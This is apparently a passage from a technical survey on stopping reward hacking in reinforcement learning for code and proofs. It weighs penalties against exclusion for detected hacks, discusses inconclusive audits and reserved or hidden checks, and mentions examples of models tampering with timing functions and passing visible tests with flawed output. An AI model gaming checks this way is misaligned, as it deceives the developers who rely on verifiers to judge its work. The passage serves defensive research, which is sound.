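Tehrani and colleagues give zero reward to a program that fails any check except the judge's, whose effect on the reward they don't specify. With zero, a detected hack earns the same as an honest failure. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group get zero, training does nothing to discourage the hack. If the hack gets −1 instead, it falls below the group's average and training makes it less likely. This is the reason to use penalties, as Ma and colleagues do in their Dafny training.

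But they make false rejections more harmful, because training then discourages good work, such as the programs that the SafeStan-aligned gate penalised for a comment.

A very large penalty can also make the other differences in reward too small to teach the model much. Suppose a group has one success with a reward of 1, six honest failures with a reward of 0, and one hack. With a penalty of −1, the success is 2 standard deviations above the honest failures. With −10, it is only 0.3 above them, so the model learns mostly to avoid the hack and little about solving the problem.

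Excluding a rejected output from the training data avoids discouraging good work that was wrongly rejected, but it doesn't discourage hacks either. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use exclusion to choose the best of many kernels. They inspect the code before compiling it, and a kernel that fails inspection can never count as the best attempt. Exclusion is enough there because no model is being trained on the verdicts. In training, a penalty suits clear evidence of tampering, such as a replaced timing function, while exclusion suits a pattern ban that often rejects legitimate code.

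### Whether "inconclusive" means "reject"

Li and colleagues never count an inconclusive audit as a pass, and Zeng and colleagues score a step zero if grading exceeds the time limit. Otherwise a program could pass by being slow or hard to analyse, and training would make such programs more common.

Rejecting inconclusive kernels can discard good ones. Li and colleagues estimate from human reviews that about 40% of their inconclusive kernels were defective, with an uncertainty range of 29–58%. If the rest were good, accepting an inconclusive kernel would be worthwhile only if the harm from a bad kernel were less than 1.5 times the benefit of a good one. Across the uncertainty range, that threshold varies from 0.7 to 2.4.

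A filter can also send undecided outputs to a slower check or a person. Excluding them from training discourages them less than giving them zero reward, but they can still become more likely, because some of the probability that failures lose during training can shift to them.

### Holding a check back from training

Moya and colleagues proved that a checker's false acceptances can't be detected from the training record alone. A check that never affects the reward can supply the missing evidence. In the coin experiment, the eight-way test of total mass didn't affect the reward, so it could measure what the gates missed. The Qwen Team's monitor was less suited to this purpose because its findings also lowered the reward.

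Hidden tests have the same benefit within a single task. In one Multi-step SWE project, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web page layout engine that passed every visible test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Only 2 visible tests covered such elements, compared with 22 hidden tests.

If a check is held back from training, training can't discourage exploits that only that check detects. If it is the best check available, the model may end up worse. A check too slow to run on every candidate is therefore the natural one to hold back. At the median time per proof, one worker would take about 8 hours to run Comparator on 300 proofs that AXLE had accepted. Finding no bad ones would put the share of bad proofs below about 1%.

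The reserved check should also fail in different ways from the training check. AXLE and Comparator both compare a proof with the same formal statement, so neither would detect that the statement itself was wrong. A person reading a sample of the statements might find the wrong ones.

A reserved check can also lose its independence gradually. If developers keep choosing the training run that scores best on it, they also favour runs that benefit from its errors. New test cases slow this down. Zeng and colleagues generate fresh inputs each time they grade an optimisation step. They also alter public tests, for example by changing the account balances in tests for the Ethereum blockchain, so that a program can't pass by reproducing published answers.
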